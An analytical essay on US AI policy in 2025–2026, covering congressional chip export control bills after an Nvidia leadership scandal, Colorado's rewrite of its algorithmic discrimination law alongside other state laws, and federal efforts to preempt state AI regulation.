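One vote that day did follow party lines. Amo proposed adding a statement that selling H200 chips to China endangered national security, and Republicans voted it down. The statement would not have restricted any sale, but it would have criticised Trump's decision. Republicans were willing to limit the president's power but not to condemn how he had used it. Democrats accepted the bill without the statement. Gregory Meeks of New York, the committee's senior Democrat, said he would have preferred a direct ban on H200 sales, but he voted for the bill's review and delay.

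| Date | Measure | Result | Who opposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | GAIN AI Act, in the defence bill | Negotiators left it out | Nvidia and the White House |
| January 12, 2026 | Remote Access Security Act, full House | 369–22 | 22 Republicans |
| January 21 | AI OVERWATCH Act, House committee | 42–2, one present | Two Republicans, Nvidia, and Sacks |
| March 26 | Chip Security Act, House committee | 42–0 | No member of the committee |
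| July 22 | House defence bill, without comparable chip limits | 219–206 | Nearly all Democrats and seven Republicans |

In the Senate, Banks introduced his own AI OVERWATCH Act in the spring. The Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party, with Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts first among the Democrats. By July, Banks had got the act into the Senate's draft defence bill. That version extended Trump's ban on selling the most advanced chips to China for 18 months and forbade blanket approvals for less advanced ones, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

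Partisan conflict over the defence bill then delayed its chip provisions. On July 14 the Senate voted 50 to 46 to begin debate, short of the 60 votes needed, because Democrats objected to Trump's military actions involving Iran and to the bill's total cost, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. A bipartisan measure in a must-pass bill does not need a separate vote, but any dispute about that bill can delay it.

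By December 4 negotiators had still not released the final text, and both chambers and the president still had to approve it. Eastland reported that the three bills had survived the talks with few changes, and described them this way:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also limit Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips in other countries.
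- The Chip Security Act would tell the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, including by foreign companies such as the Dutch firm ASML. American officials would first negotiate with allied governments, and would impose the controls on their companies afterwards.

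Lau and colleagues, writing three days earlier, described the revised OVERWATCH ban as permanent, so its length was unclear. The power to block individual licences in the first version of Mast's bill is also limited, because Congress would have only 30 days to enact a joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*), and the president could veto it. A sale the president wanted could therefore go ahead unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override the veto.

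### Why the bills advanced in 2026

The GAIN AI Act had failed despite support in both parties. In 2026, the standing of its main opponent changed.

On October 29, The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang. She was a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and large Nvidia customer that already faced allegations of helping restricted chips reach China. Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair with her on November 8 and resigned on November 12. Nvidia's board brought him back on November 23 after Trump and Vice President JD Vance lobbied its directors. Jensen Huang says he never believed she was a spy. China denies that she is one, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government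 feedback* (2026).

Republicans did much of the damage to the administration's case. On November 19 Mast released records showing that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by May. His committee later revealed that Nvidia had relayed comments from Alibaba and ByteDance to the department while it was drafting conditions for these sales.

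The White House changed its approach too. Mast said in November that the White House had contributed provisions on overseas data centres to the OVERWATCH Act, although The Korea Times noted that the administration had not endorsed any of the three bills. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 already required licences for some shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. On November 30 Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to install Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia now also supports legislation to give the remote-access rules a firmer legal basis, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

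The House had voted 369 to 22 nine months before anyone outside government had heard of the scandal, so the scandal did not create the coalition. It did weaken the people who had been blocking the coalition, as we would expect if lobbying had caused the earlier failure. The midterm elections, which came in the same fortnight, are a rival explanation. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* argues that Republican leaders had a reason to settle the terms before Democrats took over Congress in January. The scandal and the elections came too close together for anyone to separate their effects.

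Jeffries pressed for the provisions that the Republican-led Senate had drafted, rather than holding out until January, when Democrats could have written the bills themselves. Waiting offered little, because a new Democratic majority would still have faced the veto and the Senate's 60-vote rule.

The agreement may not last in this form. Senate Democrats have promised to investigate the administration's part in Jensen Huang's return, and House Democrats have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia shares linked to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. Republicans who voted down a one-paragraph rebuke in January may resist hearings designed to embarrass Trump, and chip controls could then look like a Democratic cause.

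### Objections to tracking chips

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a built-in location check would give attackers a new way into the chip and the systems that depend on it, including those of American allies. Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, made a broader version of this argument in an August 2025 post, citing the Clipper Chip, a 1990s plan to let the US government listen in on encrypted phones. Security researchers found a flaw in the design, and the government abandoned the plan.

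The comparison is a fair warning, but it does not fit a simple timing check, in which a chip only has to sign a number. No one outside needs to read the chip's data or be able to shut it down. A program that reports continuously on a customer's servers collects more data and so creates more risk. The bill also leaves room for less intrusive methods. Its 2025 text called for "feasible and appropriate" techniques, and the 2026 version allows inventory monitoring in place of location tracking. Congress could address much of the remaining objection by banning remote shut-off switches in the same bill.

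An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. That claim is hard to defend now that the Fleet Intelligence tool covers more than 100,000 chips. But the tool has not yet been shown to stop smuggling. Nvidia has not said when its new requirement will start, how it will be enforced or what happens to a customer who refuses. The 100,000 chips are also few compared with the 880,000 that the Commerce Department had approved for Chinese buyers alone.

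The main civil-liberties concern is the privacy of people who rent chips. A location check shows where a data centre is, which is seldom private, but a customer check requires a cloud company to collect identity documents and monitor how customers use its machines. Technology companies expect higher costs and privacy complaints, according to Caixin Global. A researcher who rents a few chips could reasonably object to the government keeping a record of it. The November rule avoids most of this problem by applying only to large amounts of computing power and to companies with headquarters in certain countries. A law that required checks on every customer, foreign or American, would be much harder to defend.

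Jensen Huang objects to the export controls themselves. He argues that keeping Nvidia out of China gives its Chinese competitor Huawei a protected home market, where it can grow and improve its chips. China hawks think the computing power China would gain from Nvidia's chips in the meantime matters more. This policy disagreement divides Republicans from one another more than from Democrats.

### The rule for American developers

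Biden's 2023 order required reports on training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who were training large models. Trump's repeal of the order ended both rules.

Lawmakers have since revived only one of the two ideas. A year after the repeal, 167 House Republicans voted to give the Commerce Department power over foreigners' remote use of American chips, which was also the aim of the cloud rule. No similar majority has formed for requiring reports on domestic training runs.

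Party feeling probably played some part in the repeal. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to cancel the order and said it imposed left-wing ideas on AI development. But the order also covered civil rights, workers and government purchasing, so the platform is poor evidence of what Republicans thought of the reporting threshold. Some also objected to Biden's use of the Defense Production Act to collect the reports. Hawley's bill with Blumenthal would require developers to give the government more information than the 2023 order did, which suggests that a Republican can support domestic reporting.

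Republicans and Democrats have also both objected to export controls on an American developer. In June 2026 the Trump administration used the controls to force Anthropic to withdraw public access to two of its models. Lawmakers from both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls by the end of the month (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

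Even with enough votes to pass, a reporting rule based on the size of a training run could miss important models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, with roughly 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations by outside estimates, about 3 per cent of the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order. A month later its R1 model, built on V3, came close to the best American models of the time. An American company that worked the same way would not have had to report either model.

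Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing power. Suppose the amount needed halves every year. A model that took 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2023 would take 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2026, a quarter of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then cover more small developers whose models pose little danger. They could instead base the duty on the company, for example on its total spending on AI development, or on what a model can do in tests.

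Cheaper training is a fairly weak argument against chip controls, because a company needs chips for thousands of experiments as well as the final training run, and export controls limit all of that work. But better methods do help Chinese developers do more with the chips they have, which makes any fixed limit on chip performance less effective over time.

### Rivalry with China and agreements with it

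The difference between the two halves of Biden's order suggests that rivalry with China holds much of the coalition together. Warren came close to saying so in her opening statement at the December 3 hearing. She wants much stricter regulation of AI, but said that whatever people thought of it, she had not met "a single American, Democrat or Republican" who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, told anyone looking for bipartisanship that they had found it (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The 2023 experiment also fits this explanation, since warnings about China raised support for tougher policies among voters in both parties.

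Some supporters have motives besides China. Warren spent much of the same speech on Nvidia's donations to Trump's projects and on officials' holdings of Nvidia shares, while Scott spoke of a race that one country would win. Democrats can support the same text to restrain Trump and Republicans can support it to restrain China, without sharing each other's reasons.

Promising to beat China is a good foundation for export controls but a poor one for an international agreement on compute. Under such an agreement, the United States and China might let inspectors count the chips in their largest data centres, or accept a common limit on training runs. Both countries would gain if this prevented a dangerous race. But in Mutz and Kim's study, a strong sense of competition turned some Americans against trade policies that helped both sides. Politicians who have united their parties by promising to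 beat China would have to ask the same voters to accept a deal that also benefits China.

The OVERWATCH Act would also limit what a president could offer China. China would probably ask for access to better chips in return for inspections, and a president could not agree to that if the ban were written into law. Congress could allow a deal by adding a clause that lifts the ban if China accepts verification. Democratic voters, who lean towards international coordination on AI, might welcome such a clause, but Republicans would have to vote for something they could easily portray as a gift to Beijing. China's government has denounced all three bills as attempts to turn trade and technology into weapons.

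Timing checks work the same way whether a chip's owner is a suspected smuggler or a government that has agreed to inspections, so the tools used to enforce export controls would also work for verifying an agreement. However, Nvidia's tool can only locate Nvidia's chips. If Jensen Huang is right that export controls will push Chinese companies towards Huawei, a growing share of China's computing power will come from chips that no American company can check, and an agreement would need Huawei's chips to support the same timing checks.

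## Fairness auditing: Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

Fairness audits burden American employers, lenders and landlords, while chip export rules mainly burden Nvidia and foreign buyers. Republicans and Democrats also disagree about what the auditors should look for. Colorado's legislature has voted on the issue repeatedly. In 2024 it passed the first broad state law against discrimination by AI systems. In 2026, before the law had taken effect, legislators from both parties replaced it with a much weaker one.

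### How two people can read the same ratio

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Unequal treatment means treating people differently because of their race, sex or another protected trait, as a hiring tool would if it deducted points from any CV that mentioned a women's college. Disparate impact means that a rule applied to everyone puts one of these groups at a disadvantage, and it is unlawful only when there is no good reason for the rule.

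The hiring tool in the earlier example picks 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.6, below the federal guideline of four-fifths (0.8). To reach four-fifths with the same 80 jobs, the company would have to hire 44 men and 36 women, so six jobs would go to women instead of men.

The guideline is only a first screen. If 10 men and 10 women had applied and the company had hired five of the men and three of the women, the ratio would also be 0.6, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. With 100 of each and the same hiring rates, chance would produce such a gap about once in 200 times. Even a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance may be lawful. Under federal employment law, an employer can argue that the requirement is related to the job and necessary to the business, and the applicant can respond that another method would have worked as well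 with a smaller gap.

Now suppose the job requires a licence, which 60 of the men and 36 of the women hold, and the company hired five-sixths of each licensed group. Someone who cares most about equal treatment would consider the process fair, and would object that six men would lose their jobs for being men if the company aimed at the guideline. Someone who cares most about unequal results would ask whether the work really needs the licence, because a pointless rule may have kept women out.

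The experiments on accuracy and equal results found that Republicans tend towards the first view and Democrats towards the second. They differ partly in degree, since many conservatives dislike needless licensing and few progressives want unlicensed electricians. But a more precise audit would not end the argument, because both views are consistent with the same numbers.

### The 2024 law

Robert Rodriguez, a Denver Democrat, sponsored Senate Bill 24-205. It covered "high-risk" systems, those that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), developers, who build these systems, and deployers, the organisations that use them, had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A company that followed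 a list of procedures, such as assessing a system's impact and reviewing it every year, would be presumed to have taken reasonable care unless someone proved otherwise.

*Senate Bill 24-205* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" and did not set a ratio that a hiring tool had to reach. An employer with a good legal reason for its licence rule would therefore not have broken the law just because of the gap.

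All nine of the bill's sponsors were Democrats, but the vote was less partisan than the one on insurers' algorithms in 2021. In the Senate, Democrats voted 18 to 4 in favour, and five of the 12 Republicans also voted for it, according to Colorado Capitol Watch's *House and Senate Votes for Bill*. In the House, Democrats voted 39 to 6 in favour and Republicans 16 to 2 against, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024).

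Ten Democrats voted against the bill, and some of the party's allies also opposed it. Kjersten Forseth of the Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's main union federation, testified against it at a House hearing, according to a summary from the Colorado General Assembly (2024). Governor Jared Polis, also a Democrat, signed the bill on May 17 but expressed "reservations" about its effect on innovation. He, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser, whose office would enforce the law, then signed a letter promising to revise it (The Colorado Sun, 2026).

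### Delay, a lawsuit and a replacement

Legislators failed to agree on a revision of the law in the regular session of 2025, and Polis put the subject on the agenda of a special session that August. Rodriguez's revision cleared its first committee by 4 votes to 3, along party lines, according to Colorado Politics' *Artificial intelligence bill clears first Senate special session committee* (2025). Lawmakers announced a deal a few days later, but lobbyists killed it within half a day. Legislators then rewrote Rodriguez's bill only to delay the law's start from February to June 30, 2026.

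Every senator voted for the delay. In the House, 48 members voted for it (30 Democrats and 18 Republicans) and 14 voted against, at least 11 of them Democrats (FastDemocracy, 2025). Opposition to the delay therefore came mainly from the left, while Republicans who had opposed the law supported postponing it.

| Date | Vote | Democrats (for–against) | Republicans (for–against) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 3, 2024 | SB 24-205, Senate | 18–4 | 5–7 |
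| May 8, 2024 | SB 24-205, House | 39–6 | 2–16 |
| August 21, 2025 | Rodriguez's revision, Senate committee | 4–0 | 0–3 |
| August 2025 | Delay to June 30, Senate | 23–0 | 12–0 |
| August 2025 | Delay to June 30, House | 30 for, at least 11 against | 18 for, at most three against |
| May 9, 2026 | SB 26-189, House | 43–0 | 14–6 |
| May 12, 2026 | SB 26-189, Senate | 23–0 | 11–1 |

Polis then handed the problem to a working group of technology firms, business groups, unions, consumer advocates and lawyers, which met largely in private and published a draft in March 2026.

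On April 9, Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block the 2024 law. It argued that a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination would force it to rewrite Grok's answers to suit the state's idea of fairness, violating its right to free speech. It also claimed that the law burdened business outside Colorado and violated the constitutional guarantees of due process and equal protection, according to HR Dive and Tech Times (2026). News From The States reports that xAI's lawyers quoted Polis's reservations with approval, along with similar remarks by five other leading Colorado Democrats, including Weiser, the official xAI was suing.

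The US Justice Department joined the suit on April 24. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, the department argued that liability for disparate impact "compels discrimination", because developers would have to adjust their systems by race and sex to avoid unequal results. It also argued that the law "authorizes discrimination", because it exempted tools whose sole purpose was to widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity.

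The argument about compulsion is weaker than it looks, because the law covered only unlawful impact and required reasonable care, not equal results. It still has some force, because an employer that could not predict whether a court would accept its licence rule might quietly adjust its scores to be safe, and would then be treating applicants differently by sex. No court ruled on either argument. On April 27, at both sides' request, a federal magistrate judge halted enforcement and left xAI free to seek an injunction once Colorado had settled its new rules.

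Rodriguez introduced Senate Bill 26-189 four days later. It passed the House by 57 votes to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1, and Polis signed it on May 14. Every Democrat voted for it, and the seven votes against it came from Republicans, according to a Denver Post report carried by the Miami Herald, *After two years of struggle, lawmakers are poised to rewrite* (2026).

### What went and what stayed

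The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027. It drops the duty to prevent discrimination but keeps most of what an individual applicant can ask for.

| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| Run a risk-management programme | Yes | No |
| Assess the system's impact and review it yearly | Yes | No |
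| Report discovered discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | No |
| Tell people that a system will help decide about them | Yes | Yes |
| Explain the system's part in an adverse decision | Yes | Within 30 days |
| Let people correct wrong personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Offer review by a human | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Give deployers documentation about the system | Yes | Yes |

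The human reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and must look at the evidence rather than simply accept the system's output. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before he sues.

Discrimination by software remains illegal where it was illegal before. Under the new law, using an automated system is no defence under the state's anti-discrimination acts, and courts should divide the blame between developer and deployer according to fault. Any contract clause that shifts a developer's or deployer's own liability for discrimination onto the other is void. Ordinary law can also be effective against such discrimination. Tech Times cites a tenant-screening company that settled a bias case in 2024 for more than $2.2 million, and a federal court in California that allowed a nationwide claim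 by job applicants over 40 against the software firm Workday.

But someone has to detect the pattern before anyone can sue over it. Notice, correction and review all deal with one person at a time, while disparate impact is visible only in the combined results. In the example, the software rejected 50 men and 70 women. Suppose a tenth of those rejected in each group have wrong data in their files, get it corrected and win on review. The company then hires 55 men and 37 women, and the ratio rises from 0.6 to about 0.67, still far below four-fifths. None of the remaining 63 women would know that a gap existed, because the new law does not require the company to calculate it.

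Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, compared the change to going from a walk back to a crawl. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, a policy adviser at New York University, thought dropping the assessments was wrong because they can catch bias before anyone is denied a loan. Jim Samuel of Rutgers University preferred the new approach. He thinks that data will always contain human bias, that technical attempts to remove it will have side effects, and that an explanation people can challenge serves them best.

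### Why Colorado retreated

Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws was perhaps the biggest single cause, according to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq. The federal attack was partisan in tone. Harmeet Dhillon, who heads the Justice Department's civil rights division, said that laws requiring companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" were illegal, according to Reuters. (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion.) Pam Bondi, then attorney general, accused Colorado of advancing a "radical, far left worldview".

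But the order of events suggests that the lawsuit was not the main cause. Polis had voiced his doubts in May 2024, the legislature had voted for delay in August 2025, and the working group had published its draft in March 2026. Rodriguez said the final bill was "98%" the group's work, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado lawmakers advance rewrite of 2024 law to regulate artificial intelligence* (2026). Federal pressure cannot have started the talks, but it may have shaped them, because Trump signed his order while they were under way and Rodriguez told a committee that the administration had gone in a different direction on regulating AI.

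The halt to enforcement probably also mattered because it changed what would happen if the bill failed. Until late April, the strict law would have taken effect on June 30 if the two sides deadlocked, which gave unions and consumer groups a reason to hold out for better terms. After April 27, a deadlock would have led to months in court with no law in force.

Rodriguez puts more weight on money. He told the same committee that the industry had spent enough for the legislature to have "built us our own ballroom" (Westword, 2026). He gave no figure, and a sponsor who has just given up most of his own law has reason to blame rich opponents. Still, the details support his account. Startups and venture capitalists objected most to the impact assessments, and Rodriguez tried privately to restore them but gave up because doing so would have broken the deal. Lobbying is a likely explanation for their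 removal. But the companies did not get everything they wanted. The draft had given them 90 days to fix a violation, under a provision with no end date. Rodriguez cut the period to 60 days and made the provision expire in 2030, over the objection of at least one venture capitalist in the group.

The industry also had an ally in Governor Polis, who supported a moratorium on state AI laws and set up the working group on the recommendation of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. Representative Brianna Titone, a Democratic sponsor of the 2024 law, said that Polis would not sign a bill the technology industry opposed. Democrats held 43 of the 65 House seats and 23 of the 35 Senate seats, leaving them one seat short in each chamber of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Because this dispute was between a Democratic governor and Democratic legislators, it is hard to describe as hostility between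 the parties.

Finally, the groups that lost the most accepted the result. The American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and the Chamber of Commerce both backed the bill, according to The Sum & Substance's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing*. The union federation's director, Dennis Dougherty, called it perhaps "the best we can do right now" and warned other states not to copy it. A coalition of labour and consumer groups, for which Forseth now spoke, welcomed it as a good first step. Representative Javier Mabrey, a Denver Democrat, said the bill did "nowhere near enough" but voted for it. In the gas-tax survey, more than a quarter of state legislators rejected a compromise that would have given them part of what they wanted. No Democrat rejected the Colorado bill, though the alternative was a law that nobody was enforcing.

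### Same sponsor, different votes

The two Colorado bills come close to a natural experiment on reactive devaluation. The same Democrat led both, and all the lead sponsors of each were Democrats. If Republicans had voted against the 2024 bill because of who proposed it, they would be expected to oppose its 2026 successor too. Instead, 25 of the 34 Republicans in the legislature voted for the 2026 bill, compared with seven for the 2024 bill. Three Republican senators who had voted no in 2024, Mark Baisley, Janice Rich and Rod Pelton, co-sponsored the replacement. Baisley, one of the legislature's firmest opponents of regulation, was pleased that industry leaders "can live with this".

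The text is what changed, which suggests a real disagreement over the duty to prevent discrimination. But a Republican who voted yes in 2026 was voting to scrap most of a Democratic law, so the vote is weak evidence of whether the party would have passed a notice law from scratch. CBS News' *Colorado lawmakers pass new AI Act after years-long battle* (2026) quotes Senate Republican leader Lisa Frizell praising the diverse working group, but her main complaint was that the old law had driven technology firms away.

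The duty to prevent discrimination once had some bipartisan support. Five Republican senators voted for it in 2024, and one of them, Barbara Kirkmeyer, later co-sponsored the replacement. Since the 2024 vote, Trump has made opposition to disparate-impact rules a clear party position, and a Republican legislator today would have to defy him to vote as those five did.

### Texas, Virginia and Connecticut

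In Texas, Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, first drafted a bill in late 2024 that resembled Colorado's law, with a duty of care and impact assessments. After businesses and conservative groups objected, he replaced it with a much shorter bill, which passed with support from both parties and took effect in January 2026. The law forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group, and a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent.

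Under the Texas law, the company that hired 50 men and 30 women is liable only if someone shows that it meant to keep women out. A memo or a deliberate setting in the software might prove intent. The ratio could prompt an investigation but could not decide the case. Hall points out that most of the Texas law's other duties apply to government agencies, not private firms.

Glenn Youngkin's veto in Virginia looks more partisan, because almost all the votes for that bill were Democratic. Youngkin, a Republican, argued that the bill would burden small firms and that existing laws already protected people from discrimination. But two Democratic governors had made similar complaints about costs, even though their own party had written the bills. Polis did so in Colorado, as did Ned Lamont when he threatened a veto in Connecticut.

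Connecticut's legislators returned to the subject and passed a law with votes from both parties in May 2026. The law includes rules against bias but, according to the Denver Post, focuses on employment and leaves out most of the fields that Colorado's first law covered.

| Measure | What a company must not do | Who supported it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 | Neglect reasonable care against unlawful treatment or impact | 57 Democrats and seven Republicans | Replaced before it took effect |
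| Virginia, 2025 | Much the same | Almost only Democrats | Vetoed by a Republican |
| Texas, 2025 | Discriminate on purpose | Both parties | In force |
| Colorado, 2026 | Withhold notice, correction or review | All Democrats, 25 of 34 Republicans | Starts in January 2027 |
| Connecticut, May 2026 | Discriminate, mainly in employment | Both parties | Passed |

Notice, correction and human review appeal to Republicans because they treat the applicant as an individual with a right to know and to respond, and do not require anyone to count by race or sex. They also cost little. Republicans object to a duty to prevent unequal results because a company has to sort people into groups to find a gap and may then have to change its decisions to close it.

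Democrats can still enact such a duty in states where they don't need Republican votes. Since January 2026 Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, and California's civil rights regulators adopted rules on AI in employment in 2025. In Congress, Democrats have introduced versions of an Algorithmic Accountability Act since 2019. It would require large companies to assess the impact of automated decisions, but it has never reached a floor vote.

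### Two federal orders on bias

In April 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules as far as the law allowed, and asked the attorney general to consider action against state laws that impose disparate-impact liability. The Justice Department moved against Colorado almost exactly a year later. Trump's order could not repeal the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into employment law, so private plaintiffs can still bring these claims.

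In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It allows agencies to buy only language models that are truthful, which includes admitting uncertainty, and ideologically neutral, without favouring doctrines such as DEI. Vendors must accept these terms in their contracts.

Trump therefore opposes audits for race and sex bias but demands tests for political neutrality. Many Democrats want the audits and suspect that the neutrality tests are a way to bully companies. Each party cares a good deal about one kind of bias, and package deals depend on such differences in priorities.

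### Could the parties trade one test for the other?

An auditor could run both tests with nearly the same method. She would give a hiring tool 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in whether the name is a man's or a woman's, and ask a chatbot 1,000 pairs of questions that differ only in the politician's party. Suppose the hiring tool scores the man higher in 90 pairs, the woman higher in 40, and both the same in the rest. An unbiased tool would split those 130 cases about evenly, and a split as uneven as 90 to 40 would almost never happen by chance.

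A paired test of this kind finds unequal treatment, which both parties condemn. A single law could require such tests for race, sex, religion and political views without either party giving up a principle. The tests would miss the licence case, however, because changing the name on a CV does not change whether the applicant holds a licence. Democrats would gain a safeguard against biased software, but not the one that Colorado's unions and consumer groups lost.

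A trade that included audits for disparate impact would be harder to agree on. Suppose Republicans gain 4 from tests for political bias and Democrats lose 1, while Democrats gain 4 from a duty to prevent disparate impact and Republicans lose 5, because many of them think it requires unfair treatment. The package leaves Republicans with a net loss of 1, so they refuse it even if they do not resent the Democrats' gain. Suppose instead that the duty is to measure and publish hiring rates, as in New York City's law, and that Democrats gain 2 from this and Republicans lose 1. Republicans then gain 3 overall and Democrats gain 1. Both accept if neither resents the other's gain, but because Republicans gain more, Democrats would refuse if *w*, the weight they put on the Republicans' gain, exceeded one-third.

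These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the difficulty. Publishing the rates is the most Republicans might plausibly accept, and some would suspect that it would lead to lawsuits. Legislators could lower that risk by barring plaintiffs from relying on a published ratio alone, which is close to the Texas rule.

Republicans also have little reason to make concessions for something Trump has already given them by order. That could change as the next presidential election approaches, because a Democratic president could cancel the order on the first day in office, while a statute would last until Congress repealed it. The Democratic majority that arrives in January could offer them such a statute, but no lawmaker appears to have proposed this.

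The free-speech problem affects both halves of a deal. A government can set conditions on the software it buys, which is why Trump's order covers only federal purchases. A law requiring every private chatbot to be politically neutral would face much the same objection that xAI raised against Colorado, that the state was dictating what a company's model may say. A deal would be legally safer if it left chatbots' opinions alone and tested only decisions about people, such as whether a hiring tool marks down applicants who have volunteered for a Republican or Democratic campaign.

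## Federal safety rules in exchange for limits on state laws

Technology companies and pro-industry Republicans want Congress to replace state AI laws with one set of national rules. Most Democrats and safety advocates want binding duties for frontier developers. One bill could do both, and Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have been trying to write it since June 2026. This is the clearest attempt at a package deal in American AI policy. Republicans had previously tried three times to limit state laws while offering little or nothing in return.

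### Preemption with nothing in return

The first attempt to limit state laws was a clause in Trump's tax and spending bill, which the House passed by a single vote in May 2025. The clause would have stopped states from enforcing almost any AI law for ten years, without setting any federal rules. In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote it so that states would risk losing federal broadband money if they kept regulating AI.

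Democrats opposed the clause, as they opposed the whole bill. Some Republicans opposed it for other reasons. In a letter of June 27, included in a House Judiciary Committee hearing record, seventeen Republican governors asked Thune to drop it. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said she had not noticed the clause and would have voted against the bill if she had. Marsha Blackburn wanted to protect a Tennessee law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. She and Cruz agreed to cut the ban to five years and exempt some laws of that kind, but she withdrew from the deal a day later, saying it would still let technology companies exploit children and artists.

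On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. The count exaggerates Republican support for state regulation. Republicans held 53 seats, so the clause was certain to fail once four of them sided with the 47 Democrats, and the others then had little reason to defend an unpopular provision.

Republican leaders tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill. Some members of the party wanted exceptions for state laws on child safety and fraud, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, and in December the leaders left preemption out. Negotiators also dropped the GAIN AI Act from the bill, as Nvidia had wanted. The technology industry had got one provision removed but failed to get another inserted. Removing a provision is easier because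 the people steering a must-pass bill will drop almost anything that threatens to delay it.

Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, pointed out that an executive order cannot override a state law, though Congress could.

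In Utah the administration opposed a bill by a member of the president's own party. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked at Google, sponsored a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and let whistleblowers sue. A House committee approved it without dissent. On February 12 the White House wrote to the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill went no further. Four months later Fiefia beat a sitting Republican state senator in a primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Many local issues can affect a state Senate primary, but defying the White House on AI evidently did not stop most Republican primary voters from backing him.

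The order has not led to any court ruling that overrides a state AI law. Colorado replaced its law before a judge decided the Justice Department's case. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already displace some laws like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, replied that the commission has no such power.

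### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

These setbacks gave the technology industry a reason to bargain. Only Congress could reliably override state laws, and the Senate's 60-vote rule gave Democrats bargaining power. Many lobbyists thought their best hope was Obernolte, a California Republican and former computer engineer. But in February 2026 House Republican leaders did not seem to be listening to him, according to *The Hill Republican who could get a deal on AI* (2026).

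The administration became more worried about frontier models that spring. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. In the first week of June, Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit their frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review.

On June 4 Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Developers that had trained a frontier model and earned more than $500 million a year would have to publish a safety plan and hire licensed auditors to check their compliance every six months. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. States would lose the power to regulate how companies develop AI models but could still regulate how people use them. The audits and the freeze on state laws would expire together after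 three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

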